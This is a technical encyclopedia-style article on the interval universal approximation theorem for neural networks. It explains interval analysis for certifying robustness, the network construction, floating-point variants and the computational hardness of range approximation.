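# The interval universal approximation theorem for neural networks (Wang, Albarghouthi, Prakriya and Jha, POPL 2022)

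## What the theorem says and the problem it answers

The interval universal approximation theorem concerns interval analysis, a method for bounding a neural network's outputs when its inputs may lie anywhere in some range. The method takes little computation and its bounds are always correct, but they are often much too wide. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, proved that for every continuous function on a closed and bounded region, there is a neural network that approximates it and has interval bounds as tight as one likes. They also proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient general method can build such networks.

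The question matters because researchers use interval bounds to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's decision.

### Adversarial perturbations and boxes

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values and assigns it to a class. Many neural networks can be made to assign a different class by a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The usual illustration is a stop sign that a classifier mistakes for a speed-limit sign. Training a network on adversarial examples often helps, but Baader, Mirman and Vechev note in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) that this empirical robustness does not guarantee safety. Another attack may succeed on an image where one has failed.

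A guarantee must specify precisely which changes to the input it covers. The most common choice is to limit their size in the maximum norm, which measures a change by its largest coordinate. A perturbation of size at most ε can move each coordinate by up to ε, independently of the others, so coordinate i of the input x ranges over the interval [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ + ε]. The perturbed inputs together fill a box, meaning a set of inputs with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. For example, if an image has two pixels with brightness 0.4 and 0.7, and ε is 0.1, the perturbed images fill the rectangle [0.3, 0.5] × [0.6, 0.8].

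Other norms give other shapes. Euclidean distance gives a disc in two dimensions, and the corners of the smallest box around a disc lie outside the disc.

A network is robust at x if it assigns the same class to every point of the box around x. Testing cannot establish this, because the box contains infinitely many points. Even if each pixel of a 784-pixel image can only go up by ε, go down by ε or stay the same, there are about 10³⁷⁴ variants. Ideally, one would instead compute the exact range f(B), the set of values that a function f takes on the box B. If f is continuous and has a single output, f(B) is an interval [l, u] that runs from the minimum of f on B to its maximum. Knowing these two numbers for a network would make robustness trivial to check, but they are hard to compute.

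### Interval analysis

Interval analysis replaces the exact range with an approximation. It is the simplest useful case of abstract interpretation, a framework that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs. An abstract interpreter runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of single values. For each operation, it has a rule that turns a description of the possible inputs into one that covers every possible output. Interval analysis describes each number in the computation with an interval. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, notes that interval arithmetic is older than computer science, since scientists have long used it to track accumulated measurement errors. The use of interval analysis to verify neural networks dates from 2018.

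Wang and colleagues treat a network as any formula that one can assemble from constants, inputs, sums, multiplication by a constant and an activation function, which is the non-linear step in a network. Constants and inputs are simple: a constant c becomes [c, c], and each input becomes its side of the box. The other operations have these rules:

- Addition: [l₁, u₁] + [l₂, u₂] = [l₁ + l₂, u₁ + u₂].
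- Scaling by c: the result runs from the smaller of c·l and c·u to the larger, so a negative c swaps the two ends.
- A monotonically increasing activation t: the result is [t(l), t(u)].

The rule for activations covers most functions in common use, including the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), and the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the rules with the small network σ(x₁ + 0.5x₂), on the box where x₁ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0.6, 1]. Multiplying x₂ by 0.5 gives [0.3, 0.5], and adding x₁ gives [0.3, 1.5]. Applying the sigmoid σ gives [σ(0.3), σ(1.5)], or roughly [0.57, 0.82]. This is the exact range because each input occurs only once in the formula.

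The final interval is the interval bound, N#(B), of the network N on the box B. It is sound, meaning that it always contains the exact range N(B), because each rule covers every value its operation could produce, and this stays true when the rules are chained. A sound method never certifies a false claim about a network.

Interval analysis is incomplete, meaning that it can fail to certify a true property. The standard example is x − x with x in [0, 1]. The true answer is always 0, but interval analysis computes [0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1] because its rules treat the two occurrences of x as independent. Albarghouthi calls the interval domain "non-relational" because it records limits for each quantity but not how one quantity depends on another.

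Suppose a network sorts inputs into two classes, according to whether its output is below 0.5. Wang and colleagues call the network provably robust at x, for perturbations up to ε, if its interval bound on the box around x lies entirely below 0.5 or entirely at or above it. Because the interval bound is sound, a provably robust network is robust. A robust network may still have an interval bound that straddles 0.5, in which case it is not provably robust.

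### One function, two networks

The looseness of the bound depends on how a network computes its function. Consider

- the difference network, ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x), and
- the nested network, ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

They compute the same function, which is 1 for x ≤ 0, 1 − x for x between 0 and 1, and 0 for x ≥ 1. Its exact range on the box [−1, 0] is therefore the single value 1.

In the difference network, when x is in [−1, 0], 1 − x is in [1, 2] and −x is in [0, 1]. Neither interval contains negative numbers, so the ReLUs leave both unchanged. Subtracting [0, 1] means adding [−1, 0], which gives [1, 2] + [−1, 0] = [0, 2]. The output could reach 2 only if x were −1 in the first term and 0 in the second.

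For the nested network, the inner ReLU maps [−1, 0] to [0, 0], because every number in the interval is at most 0. Then 1 − [0, 0] is [1, 1], which the outer ReLU does not change, so the interval bound is [1, 1], which is exact.

Both networks can serve as classifiers with the threshold 0.5. At the input x = −0.5 with ε = 0.5, both are robust, since their output is 1 throughout the box. Only the nested network is provably robust, because the difference network's interval, [0, 2], includes values below 0.5.

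On a box of width w to the left of zero, the difference network has the interval bound [1 − w, 1 + w], so the error shrinks to zero as the box shrinks to a point. One can also make the error of any network arbitrarily large without changing its outputs, by adding k·x − k·x, which widens the interval bound by k·w at each end. This is a simple instance of Albarghouthi's general remark that one can always rewrite a network into a form that defeats abstract interpretation.

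Baader and colleagues make this point with the same function but a different pair of networks. The function's exact range on the box [0, 1] is [0, 1]. Interval analysis returns [0, 3/2] for one network and [0, 1] for the other.

### Why classical universal approximation is not enough

Neural networks can approximate any continuous function. George Cybenko proved this in 1989 for networks with sigmoidal activations on the unit cube. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published another early version the same year and showed that a single hidden layer of neurons is enough. The usual form of this universal approximation theorem is that, for any continuous function f on a compact (closed and bounded) domain and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a network N with |N(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ at every point x.

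The classical condition applies to single points, and interval bounds on larger boxes can behave quite differently. The difference network and the nested network both meet this condition with no error, so the classical theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Someone who relied on it might obtain an accurate and robust network that interval analysis cannot certify.

An exact verifier would remove the difficulty. If N is within δ of f everywhere, then the minimum and maximum of N on any box are within δ of those of f, and the verifier would find them. Exact verifiers exist for ReLU networks, using logical solvers or integer programming, but they do not scale to large networks. The open question was whether every continuous function has an accurate network approximation whose minimum and maximum on a box can be bounded closely with little computation.

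### The theorem

The answer needs a notion of approximation that refers to boxes. Let f be a continuous function with real values on a compact domain C in m-dimensional space. For a box B inside C, write l and u for the minimum and maximum of f on B. Wang and colleagues define a network N as an interval approximation of f within δ if, for every box B in C,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ N#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

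The inclusion on the right limits how far the interval bound may extend beyond the exact range of f, and the one on the left limits how far it may fall short. Together they place the ends of N#(B) within δ of l and u. If the exact range is narrower than 2δ, the interval on the left is empty, so that inclusion holds automatically. The ends are still within δ of l and u because N must also approximate f at the points where f attains its minimum and maximum, and by soundness N#(B) contains the outputs of N at those points.

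The theorem is that for every continuous function f on a compact domain, every squashable activation t and every δ above 0, some neural network whose only activation is t is an interval approximation of f within δ. Squashable activations are, roughly, those from which one can build a monotone function that levels off at two different heights. They include ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and most others in use.

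The network may depend on f, t and δ, but not on the box. A single network must therefore give tight bounds on every box, from tiny ones to those that span most of the domain, and pointwise accuracy does not guarantee this.

A box can also be a single point x. Then l and u both equal f(x), interval analysis reduces to ordinary evaluation of the network, and the condition becomes |N(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ. The classical theorem for these activations is therefore a special case, except that the interval version does not guarantee a single hidden layer.

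N#(B) always contains the exact range of N, but it may not contain the exact range of f, since N only approximates f. For example, if f ranges from 0 to 1 on a box B and δ is 0.1, the theorem allows N#(B) to be [0.05, 0.95] or [−0.1, 1.1]. This is not a problem for certification, because the certificate is about N, the network that someone will run. Widening N#(B) by δ at each end gives an interval guaranteed to contain the range of f.

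The result also holds for more precise abstract interpretation methods, such as those that bound outputs with zonotopes or polyhedra instead of boxes. Their bounds lie between the exact range of N and the interval bound, so they are at least as close to the target.

### Origin and publication

Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev, of ETH Zurich, first proved the theorem for ReLU networks, with the same pair of inclusions, in a paper at the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations. Methods for training certifiable networks seemed to have stopped improving, and they asked whether such training could ever succeed or faced a fundamental limit. Their theorem rules out one possible limit by showing that accurate networks with tight interval bounds exist. They left open how large such a network must be and how hard it is to find one with standard optimisation methods.

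Wang, Albarghouthi and Jha, all at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, released the first version of their paper in July 2020 as *Abstract Universal Approximation*. It extended Baader and colleagues' result beyond ReLU. By July 2021 the paper had its present title, a fourth author, Gautam Prakriya of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and the hardness result. The hardness result bears on the second of Baader and colleagues' open questions, but it concerns the worst case for efficient algorithms in general, whereas they had asked about standard optimisation. The programme of POPL, a leading conference on programming languages, lists *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* for 20 January 2022, and the article appears in volume 6 of the *Proceedings of the ACM on Programming Languages*.

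Albarghouthi discusses both theorems briefly in his textbook. He writes that abstract interpretation works well in practice even though it can make "stupid mistakes", and he presents the two papers as helping to explain why. They can explain only part of it, because the theorems guarantee that a verifiable network exists close to any robust one, whereas practitioners verify whatever network their training produced. He also gives the "bad news" that the construction of the verifiable network is likely exponential in the size of the domain.

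## How the network is built

Wang and colleagues prove the theorem by showing how to construct the network. Like Baader and colleagues, who worked with ReLU networks, they build small networks that detect whether an input lies in a given box, then combine many of them so that the interval bounds stay tight.

### Activations with two limits

The basic component is a function that switches from 0 to 1 at a chosen point. An activation function t is squashable if it never decreases and has different finite limits as x → −∞ and x → ∞. It is also squashable if the ordinary operations of a network can combine copies of t into such a function.

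Sigmoid and tanh have two limits already. ReLU does not, because it grows without bound. The same is true of softplus, log(1 + eˣ), and of ELU, which equals x for positive x and eˣ − 1 otherwise. For these three, Wang and colleagues use

t′(x) = t(1 − t(−x)).

As x rises, t(−x) falls, so 1 − t(−x) rises and t′ rises with it. Let c be the limit of t on the left. As x → −∞, t(−x) grows without bound, which drives the input of the outer t towards −∞ and its output towards c. As x → ∞, t(−x) approaches c, so t′ approaches t(1 − c). The limits are therefore:

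- for ReLU, 0 and ReLU(1) = 1;
- for softplus, 0 and log(1 + e), or about 1.31;
- for ELU, −1 and ELU(2) = 2.

With ReLU, t′ is the mirror image of the nested network ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). Interval analysis of t′ is exact for all three activations because x occurs only once in the formula and every operation is monotone. Shifting and scaling the output moves the two limits to 0 and 1, and from here on t stands for the resulting function.

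The proof uses only the limits, but in practice monotonicity makes the interval rule for t easy to compute. Polynomials, including the identity function t(x) = x, cannot work because networks with polynomial activations fail even at classical, pointwise approximation, as Leshno and colleagues showed in 1993.

### From a step to an indicator

A sigmoid switches gradually and never quite reaches its limits. Multiplying its input by a large number μ makes the switch steeper. To choose μ, fix an error θ and a distance ε within which the switch must happen. Here ε is the spacing of a grid laid over the domain, not the size of a perturbation. Because t has limits 0 and 1, there is some D such that t(x) is within θ of 1 for x ≥ D and within θ of 0 for x ≤ −D. Setting

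μ = 2D/ε

makes t(μx) nearly a step: it is within θ of 1 when x ≥ ε/2 and within θ of 0 when x ≤ −ε/2.

Subtracting one step from another gives an indicator for an interval [a, b]:

t̂(x) = t(μ(x + ε/2 − a)) − t(μ(x − ε/2 − b)).

The first step switches on just before a, and the second cancels it just after b. The result is close to 1 on [a, b] and close to 0 at distance ε or more from the interval. It moves between these values in the two margins of width ε.

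For the sigmoid σ with μ = 10, the interval [0, 1] and spacing 1, the formula becomes σ(10(x + 0.5)) − σ(10(x − 1.5)). On the box [0, 1], the first term ranges from σ(5) ≈ 0.993 to almost 1, and the second from almost 0 to σ(−5) ≈ 0.007. Interval subtraction gives about [0.987, 1]. On the box [2, 3], the first term is almost exactly 1 and the second lies between 0.993 and 1, so the interval bound is about [0, 0.007].

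This is a difference of two terms, like the difference network ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x), and interval analysis again bounds the terms as if they were independent. The bound loses little precision on the two boxes above, because both terms are nearly constant there. On the wide box [−2, 3], each term ranges over almost all of [0, 1], so the interval bound is about [−1, 1], although the function is never negative.

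For a box G in m dimensions, the indicator network applies t̂ to each coordinate, adds the results and passes the sum through another steep step:

N_G(x) = t(μ(H₁(x₁) + … + H_m(x_m) + ε/2)), where Hᵢ(xᵢ) = t̂ᵢ(xᵢ) − (1 − 2θ).

If x lies in G, every t̂ᵢ exceeds 1 − 2θ, so every Hᵢ is positive and the final step gives nearly 1. If x lies outside the neighbourhood of G (G enlarged by ε on every side), at least one coordinate has t̂ᵢ below θ, so its Hᵢ is below 3θ − 1. The other m − 1 terms are at most 2θ each, so the sum is below (2m + 1)θ − 1. Choosing θ ≤ 1/(4m + 2) keeps the sum below −0.5, and the final step gives nearly 0.

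The formal proof requires a spacing ε below 0.5, so that a sum below −0.5 is also below −ε and is still far enough below the switch after the network adds ε/2. The example uses a spacing of 1 only for illustration.

The same argument holds for interval bounds, because a box that lies entirely outside the neighbourhood of G is separated from it along at least one coordinate. N_G#(B) is within θ of 1 if B lies in G, and within θ of 0 if B lies entirely outside the neighbourhood. For any other box, it stays inside [0, 1] because the final step only produces values in that range. Wang and colleagues plot the two-dimensional case for the unit square with μ = 10 and 2θ = 0.05. The interval bound is about [0.997, 0.998] on the square and about [0.016, 0.019] on the box [0, 1] × [2, 3].

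### Cutting the function into slices

The usual way to approximate f at single points is to divide the domain into grid cells, multiply the indicator of each cell by the value of f there, and add the results. This fails for boxes that span many cells. For example, suppose f(x) = sin(2x) + 1, the cells have width 0.1, and the box B = [0, π/4] overlaps eight of them. On B, each of the eight indicators ranges from about 0 to about 1. No point lies in all eight cells, but interval analysis includes the case where all eight indicators equal 1 at once, so it returns an upper bound above 13 when the true maximum is 2.

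Baader and colleagues solved this by cutting the function horizontally. Assume that the minimum of f is 0, which one can arrange by adding a constant. Wang and colleagues use slices of height τ = δ/3. Slice i is the part of f between the heights iτ and (i + 1)τ:

- fᵢ(x) = 0 where f(x) ≤ iτ,
- fᵢ(x) = f(x) − iτ where f(x) is between iτ and (i + 1)τ,
- fᵢ(x) = τ where f(x) is higher.

The slices add up to f. In the paper's example, f(x) = sin(2x) + 1 and δ = 1.2, so τ = 0.4 and five slices are nonzero somewhere. At a point where f is 1.3, they contribute 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.

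The network treats each slice as all or nothing. For slice i, it adds the indicators of all grid boxes on which f lies above the top of the slice, subtracts 0.5 and applies a steep step:

Nᵢ(x) = t(μ(Σ N_G(x) − 0.5)).

The complete network is N = τ(N₀ + N₁ + …). The outer step confines each Nᵢ to [0, 1] even when the bound on the sum of indicators is loose, so the bound for one slice is off by at most τ.

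This sum includes every box with corners on the grid, not just the individual cells. If B spans several cells, each cell's indicator has a lower bound near 0 on B, and so does the sum of these indicators. But the indicator of a larger grid box that contains all of B has a lower bound near 1, which is enough to switch the slice on.

The grid spacing ε must be small enough that f changes by less than τ when no coordinate moves by more than ε. Such a spacing exists because a continuous function on a compact domain is uniformly continuous. In the example, the slope of f never exceeds 2 in magnitude, so any spacing below 0.2 is enough.

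With spacing 0.1 on the domain [−2, 2], one can work out the bounds for B = [0, π/4], where f runs from 1 to 2:

| Heights covered by the slice | Exact range of the slice on B | Interval bound, to within a small error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | [0.4, 0.4] | [0.4, 0.4] |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | [0.4, 0.4] | [0.4, 0.4] |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | [0.2, 0.4] | [0, 0.4] |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | [0, 0.4] | [0, 0.4] |
| 1.6 to 2.0 | [0, 0.4] | [0, 0] |
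| Total | [1, 2] | [0.8, 1.6] |

The top slice stays at 0 because f never rises above 2.0. Both ends of the total are within 0.4 of the correct values, well inside the tolerance of 1.2.

### Why the total error stays within δ

In general, the minimum l of f on B lies in some slice p, and the maximum u lies in some slice q. The first case is when p and q differ by at least three.

- For slices up to p − 2, f is far above the slice on all of B, and the bound for Nᵢ is within θ of 1.
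- For slices from q + 2 upwards, f is far below the slice on all of B, and the bound is within θ of 0.
- For slices from p + 2 to q − 2, f is below the slice at some points of B and above it at others. The exact range of the slice is [0, τ], and the network's bound is almost the same.
- Only slices p − 1, p and p + 1 near the minimum, and q − 1, q and q + 1 near the maximum, can lose precision.

The three slices near the minimum affect only the lower end of the interval bound. Ignoring the small errors θ, that end lies between (p − 1)τ and (p + 2)τ, which is within 2τ of l. The errors from all the slices add at most another τ, because the proof takes θ to be at most 1 divided by the number of slices. So the lower end is within 3τ = δ of l. The same reasoning applies to the upper end. When p and q are closer together, fewer slices are imprecise. The calculation does not depend on how many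 grid cells B spans.

Baader and colleagues can use thicker slices, of height δ/2, because their ReLU indicators reach 0 and 1 exactly and leave no small errors to add up.

### The size of the network

Each indicator network uses 2m + 1 activations, two for each coordinate and one for the final step. With ReLU, each step t′ takes two ReLUs, so the total is 4m + 2. Wang and colleagues compare this with 10m − 3 for the construction of Baader and colleagues, which takes the minimum of 2m ramps, one for each side of the box. For a 28 × 28 image, where m is 784, the counts are 3,138 and 7,837. Baader and colleagues themselves count 6m − 1 for their construction, but their formula for the minimum of two numbers contains four ReLUs, which brings the count to 10m − 3. The whole network needs three layers of activations, or six of ReLUs, whatever the function.

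The saving is small compared with the number of indicators. With ten cells per side, each axis has 11 grid points and 55 intervals that begin and end on the grid, so there are 55^m grid boxes in m dimensions. This is about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ for m = 10 and about 10¹³⁶⁴ for a 28 × 28 image. A grid box needs an indicator only if f lies above at least the lowest slice on it, but for many functions a large share of the boxes need one. The cells alone number 10^m, so even the pointwise method is exponential in m on a grid. A smaller δ requires more cells per side, and doubling that number multiplies the number of boxes by almost 4^m.

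These figures describe one construction, and by themselves they do not exclude a smaller network.

### What changes in floating-point arithmetic

The proof assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision and a largest finite value. The steepness μ can exceed that value. In the sums of indicators, θ must be at most 1 divided by four times the number of grid boxes, so that many small errors cannot add up to a false detection. The sigmoid can meet this bound with a manageable μ because it approaches its limits exponentially fast. With ten cells per side and 784 inputs, μ is about 63,000. The softsign function, x/(1 + |x|), is also squashable but approaches its limits slowly. For the same grid, it would need a μ of about 10¹³⁶⁶, whereas the largest 64-bit floating-point number is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸.

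Rounding can also cause errors. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that, in 32-bit arithmetic, the minimum network of Baader and colleagues computes the minimum of 1 and 10⁻¹⁰ as 0, because 1 + 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ both round to 1. They also cite work by Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein showing that a network with a valid robustness proof over the real numbers can still be open to attack when it runs in floating point.

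Hwang and colleagues prove a separate theorem for floating-point networks that is stronger than the original in several ways. Let f be any real-valued function, continuous or not, and round its values to the nearest floating-point number. Then there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds on every box in [−1, 1]^d are exactly the minimum and maximum of the rounded function, with no tolerance δ. The theorem covers the standard 16-, 32- and 64-bit formats and the correctly rounded versions of ReLU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activations. As a corollary, for every robust floating-point classifier, some network makes the same predictions and can be proved robust with interval analysis.

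The network can be exact on every point and box because there are only finitely many of them. The common 16-bit format, for example, has 30,721 distinct values from −1 to 1. Over the real numbers there are infinitely many points and boxes, and exact bounds are impossible even for some simple functions.

The proof by Hwang and colleagues again uses indicators and levels, but its step functions are exact. They apply the activation and a rounded linear operation repeatedly, until rounding has merged all values on one side of a threshold into one floating-point number and all values on the other side into the next. No floating-point number lies between these two, so the indicator needs no margin. They then build indicators of boxes, combine these into indicators of arbitrary sets, and add the indicators of the sets on which f reaches each successive floating-point value.

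The theorem even holds for the identity activation. Over the real numbers, a network with this activation can compute only functions of the form Ax + b. Rounding removes that restriction. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 and then subtracting 1 leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but turns 10⁻¹⁰ into 0, which no function of the form Ax + b does. The theorem therefore implies that programs that use only floating-point additions, multiplications and constants can reproduce any terminating program that takes finite floating-point inputs and returns finite or infinite numbers.

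Conversely, some squashable activations fail in floating-point arithmetic. An activation that is constant on all finite floating-point numbers and rises only beyond their range satisfies the conditions of Wang and colleagues, but floating-point networks that use it cannot represent every function. A single-input network that never applies the activation is monotone. A single-input network that does apply it gives the same output for 0 and the smallest positive floating-point number, because the activation receives finite values in both cases and is constant on them.

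Hwang and colleagues published Python code for their construction, but the construction is not a practical way to build large networks. For a fixed number of inputs, the depth does not depend on the target function. The width, however, grows with the number of boxes, because the proof uses an indicator for every box contained in each of the sets. In the 16-bit format, one coordinate has about 4.7 × 10⁸ intervals, compared with 55 on the ten-cell grid, and two coordinates give about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ boxes. Hwang and colleagues suggest that theorems tailored to more precise methods, such as zonotopes or polyhedra, "may yield more compact constructions".

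The theorem also assumes that the computer adds numbers from left to right. Changing the order of a floating-point sum can change the result. The theorem does not require correctly rounded activations, but Hwang and colleagues use correct rounding to show that ReLU, sigmoid and the other named activations meet its conditions. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) allows any order of addition and activations computed with a bounded error. It shows that networks using some broad classes of activation implementations cannot represent every function between floating-point numbers exactly. It also proves that, under mild conditions, a form of distinguishability is enough to ensure that networks can.

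## Why building such a network is computationally hard

The number of indicator networks in the construction grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so Wang and colleagues asked whether any efficient construction exists. They showed that an efficient construction could be used to solve problems that complexity theorists have long believed to be intractable.

### Satisfiable formulas and tautologies

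An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of its input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have an efficient algorithm, and NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. The standard example of a problem in NP is satisfiability. A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and it is satisfiable if some assignment of truth values makes it true. That assignment is the short proof. It is easy to check but may be hard to find, since m variables have 2^m possible assignments.

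coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. The standard example is deciding whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true under every assignment. A single assignment that makes the formula false proves that the answer is "no".

A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP, and coNP-hard if the same holds for coNP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm. Most also believe the stronger statement that coNP is not a subset of NP, though nobody has proved either.

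### Range approximation

Let N be a network whose m inputs and one output all lie between 0 and 1, and let l and u be its minimum and maximum output over [0, 1]^m. Range approximation within δ means finding numbers a ≤ b such that a is within δ of l and b is within δ of u.

Range approximation is easier than building a network with tight interval bounds, because it concerns one box instead of all boxes and a network instead of an arbitrary continuous function, and any method may be used to find a and b. Suppose that an efficient method could turn N into a second network that is an interval approximation of N within δ. One pass of interval analysis through the second network, on the box [0, 1]^m, would then return a and b. So if range approximation has no efficient algorithm, no such method exists. More precise bounds, such as those from zonotopes or polyhedra, do not avoid the problem, because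 an efficient way of computing them would also solve range approximation.

Wang and colleagues prove that the difficulty depends on δ in an all-or-nothing way:

- If δ is at least 1/2, the answer a = b = 1/2 is always correct, because l and u both lie between 0 and 1.
- If δ is below 1/2, range approximation is both NP-hard and coNP-hard.

The task is NP-hard even with a tolerance of 0.49, although a tolerance of 0.5 requires no computation. Many other NP-hard optimisation problems become easy when an approximate answer is enough. This one remains hard at 0.49 because a steep activation at the end of a network can stretch a small difference in its input to almost the full distance between 0 and 1.

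### Encoding a formula as a network

The proof of NP-hardness turns a formula into a network whose maximum output reveals whether the formula is satisfiable. It uses formulas in a standard form called 3-SAT. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins three literals with "or", and the formula joins k clauses with "and". The paper's example has two clauses:

(X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₄).

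The network has one input xᵢ for each variable Xᵢ. The number xᵢ represents the literal Xᵢ, and 1 − xᵢ represents ¬Xᵢ. Three kinds of step do the rest, each a stretched, scaled and shifted copy of the squashable activation:

| Step | Input | Low output | High output |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | one literal | −0.2 to −0.1, if the input is at most 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6, if the input is at least 0.7 |
| t₂ | sum of the three t₁ values in a clause | −1 or less, if the input is at most 0 | 1/(2k) to 1/k, if the input is at least 0.1 |
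| t₃ | sum of the t₂ values of all clauses | below 1/2 − δ, if the input is at most 0 | above 1/2 + δ, if the input is at least 0.5 |

For the example, where k = 2, this gives a network with nine activations:

- c₁ = t₂(t₁(x₁) + t₁(1 − x₂) + t₁(x₃))
- c₂ = t₂(t₁(1 − x₁) + t₁(x₂) + t₁(x₄))
- y = t₃(c₁ + c₂)

The formula is true when X₁ and X₂ are true and X₃ and X₄ are false, which corresponds to the input (1, 1, 0, 0). In the first clause, x₁ contributes at least 0.5 and the other two literals at least −0.2 each, so the sum is at least 0.1 and c₁ is at least 1/4. In the second clause, x₂ has the same effect, so c₂ is also at least 1/4. The input of t₃ is therefore at least 1/2, and y exceeds 1/2 + δ. The same argument works for any satisfiable formula, because k clauses that each contribute at least 1/(2k) add up to at least 1/2.

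The converse takes more care, because the inputs can be fractions that correspond to no truth value. Suppose that y exceeds 1/2 − δ at some input. One can then recover a satisfying assignment:

1. The input of t₃ must be above 0.
2. No clause can contribute −1 or less, because the other k − 1 clauses contribute at most 1/k each and could not make up for it.
3. In every clause, the three t₁ values must therefore add up to more than 0. This requires at least one literal above 0.6, since a literal of 0.6 or less contributes at most −0.1.
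4. Now make Xᵢ true if xᵢ is at least 0.6, and false otherwise. If the literal above 0.6 is xᵢ, then Xᵢ is true. If it is 1 − xᵢ, then xᵢ is below 0.4, so Xᵢ is false and ¬Xᵢ is true.

Every clause now contains a true literal, so the formula is satisfiable. Therefore, if a formula is unsatisfiable, the maximum of its network is at most 1/2 − δ.

An algorithm for range approximation returns a number b within δ of the maximum. This b is above 1/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so comparing b with 1/2 decides satisfiability. Range approximation is therefore NP-hard.

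Ordinary interval analysis of the same network cannot distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. On the box [0, 1]^m every literal ranges over [0, 1], so the upper bound is at least 0.5 for every t₁, at least 1/(2k) for every t₂, and above 1/2 + δ for y. The bound for y is this high even when the formula is unsatisfiable and the true maximum is at most 1/2 − δ.

To prove coNP-hardness, Wang and colleagues encode formulas in which each clause joins three literals with "and" and the clauses are joined with "or". The network's minimum is at least 1/2 + δ if the formula is a tautology and below 1/2 − δ otherwise, so one can tell from the number a whether the formula is a tautology.

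### The label "Δ₂-intermediate"

Wang and colleagues call range approximation "Δ₂-intermediate" for δ below 1/2, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and coNP but no harder than Δ₂. They define Δ₂ as the overlap of Σ₂ and Π₂, two classes in the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP and coNP. Solving a problem in NP means deciding whether there is some u that passes an efficient check. In Σ₂, the check involves both u and v, and the task is to decide whether there is some u such that every v passes the check together with u. In Π₂, the task is to decide whether for every u there is some v that passes the check together with u.

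The upper limit comes from writing out what it means for a network's range to be [a, b]. Some input x must have output a, some input y must have output b, and every input z must have an output between a and b. The condition on z does not depend on x or y, so the "there is" and the "for every" can come in either order, which places the problem in both classes. The upper limit assumes that the network runs in polynomial time and that its inputs have finite precision, but the hardness result needs neither assumption.

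Textbooks usually define Δ₂ differently, as the class of problems that an efficient algorithm could solve given instant answers to questions in NP. That class lies inside the overlap of Σ₂ and Π₂, but nobody knows whether the two are equal. Under the same two assumptions, range approximation also meets this stricter definition. The question of whether some input produces an output of at least v is in NP, so an algorithm can approximate the maximum by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. With δ = 0.05, four questions are enough for the maximum and four more for the minimum.

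Range approximation has no efficient algorithm if P and NP differ. Wang and colleagues also say that it is strictly harder than NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP, but this result needs a different assumption, that coNP is not a subset of NP.

### Other results on verification

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input and output that satisfy given linear constraints. The constraints usually describe a fault, so this is the problem of finding a bug. The encoding above shows that the problem is also NP-hard for every squashable activation, using the constraints that all inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that the output exceeds 0.5.

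Wang and colleagues describe their result as the first to classify the complexity of a verification task rather than bug finding. For yes-or-no questions the difference is small, because a network is correct exactly when it has no bug, so the NP-hardness of finding bugs makes verification coNP-hard. The larger advance is that range approximation remains hard even when the answer may be off by almost half of the possible output range, whereas the earlier result concerns exact constraints.

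The encoding needs three layers of activations, or six with ReLU. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that exact verification is coNP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output. Verification here means deciding whether the output stays below a given threshold on a given set of inputs, and it is hard for every set that contains an open region. The proof starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. For each edge between vertices i and j, the network computes the weight times |xᵢ − xⱼ|, using two ReLUs for the absolute value, and sums the results. The output is positive somewhere exactly when the vertices can be split into two groups so that the edges between them have a positive total weight. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete.

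Enumeration can solve the problem for these shallow networks. With d inputs and h hidden neurons, it needs to check at most 2h^(d−1) directions, which is practical only when d is small. For 10 inputs and 100 neurons, the limit is 2 × 10¹⁸ directions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that such brute-force methods are "basically best possible" in how their running time depends on the number of inputs. It suggests special architectures, or training methods that guarantee efficient verification, as possible ways around this.

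### What the hardness result covers

The theorem rules out an efficient general method that takes any network and returns one with tight interval bounds on every box. This is a worst-case result. The networks in the proof encode logical formulas, and a network trained on images may not resemble them. Similarly, satisfiability is NP-complete, yet modern solvers handle many large formulas that arise in practice.

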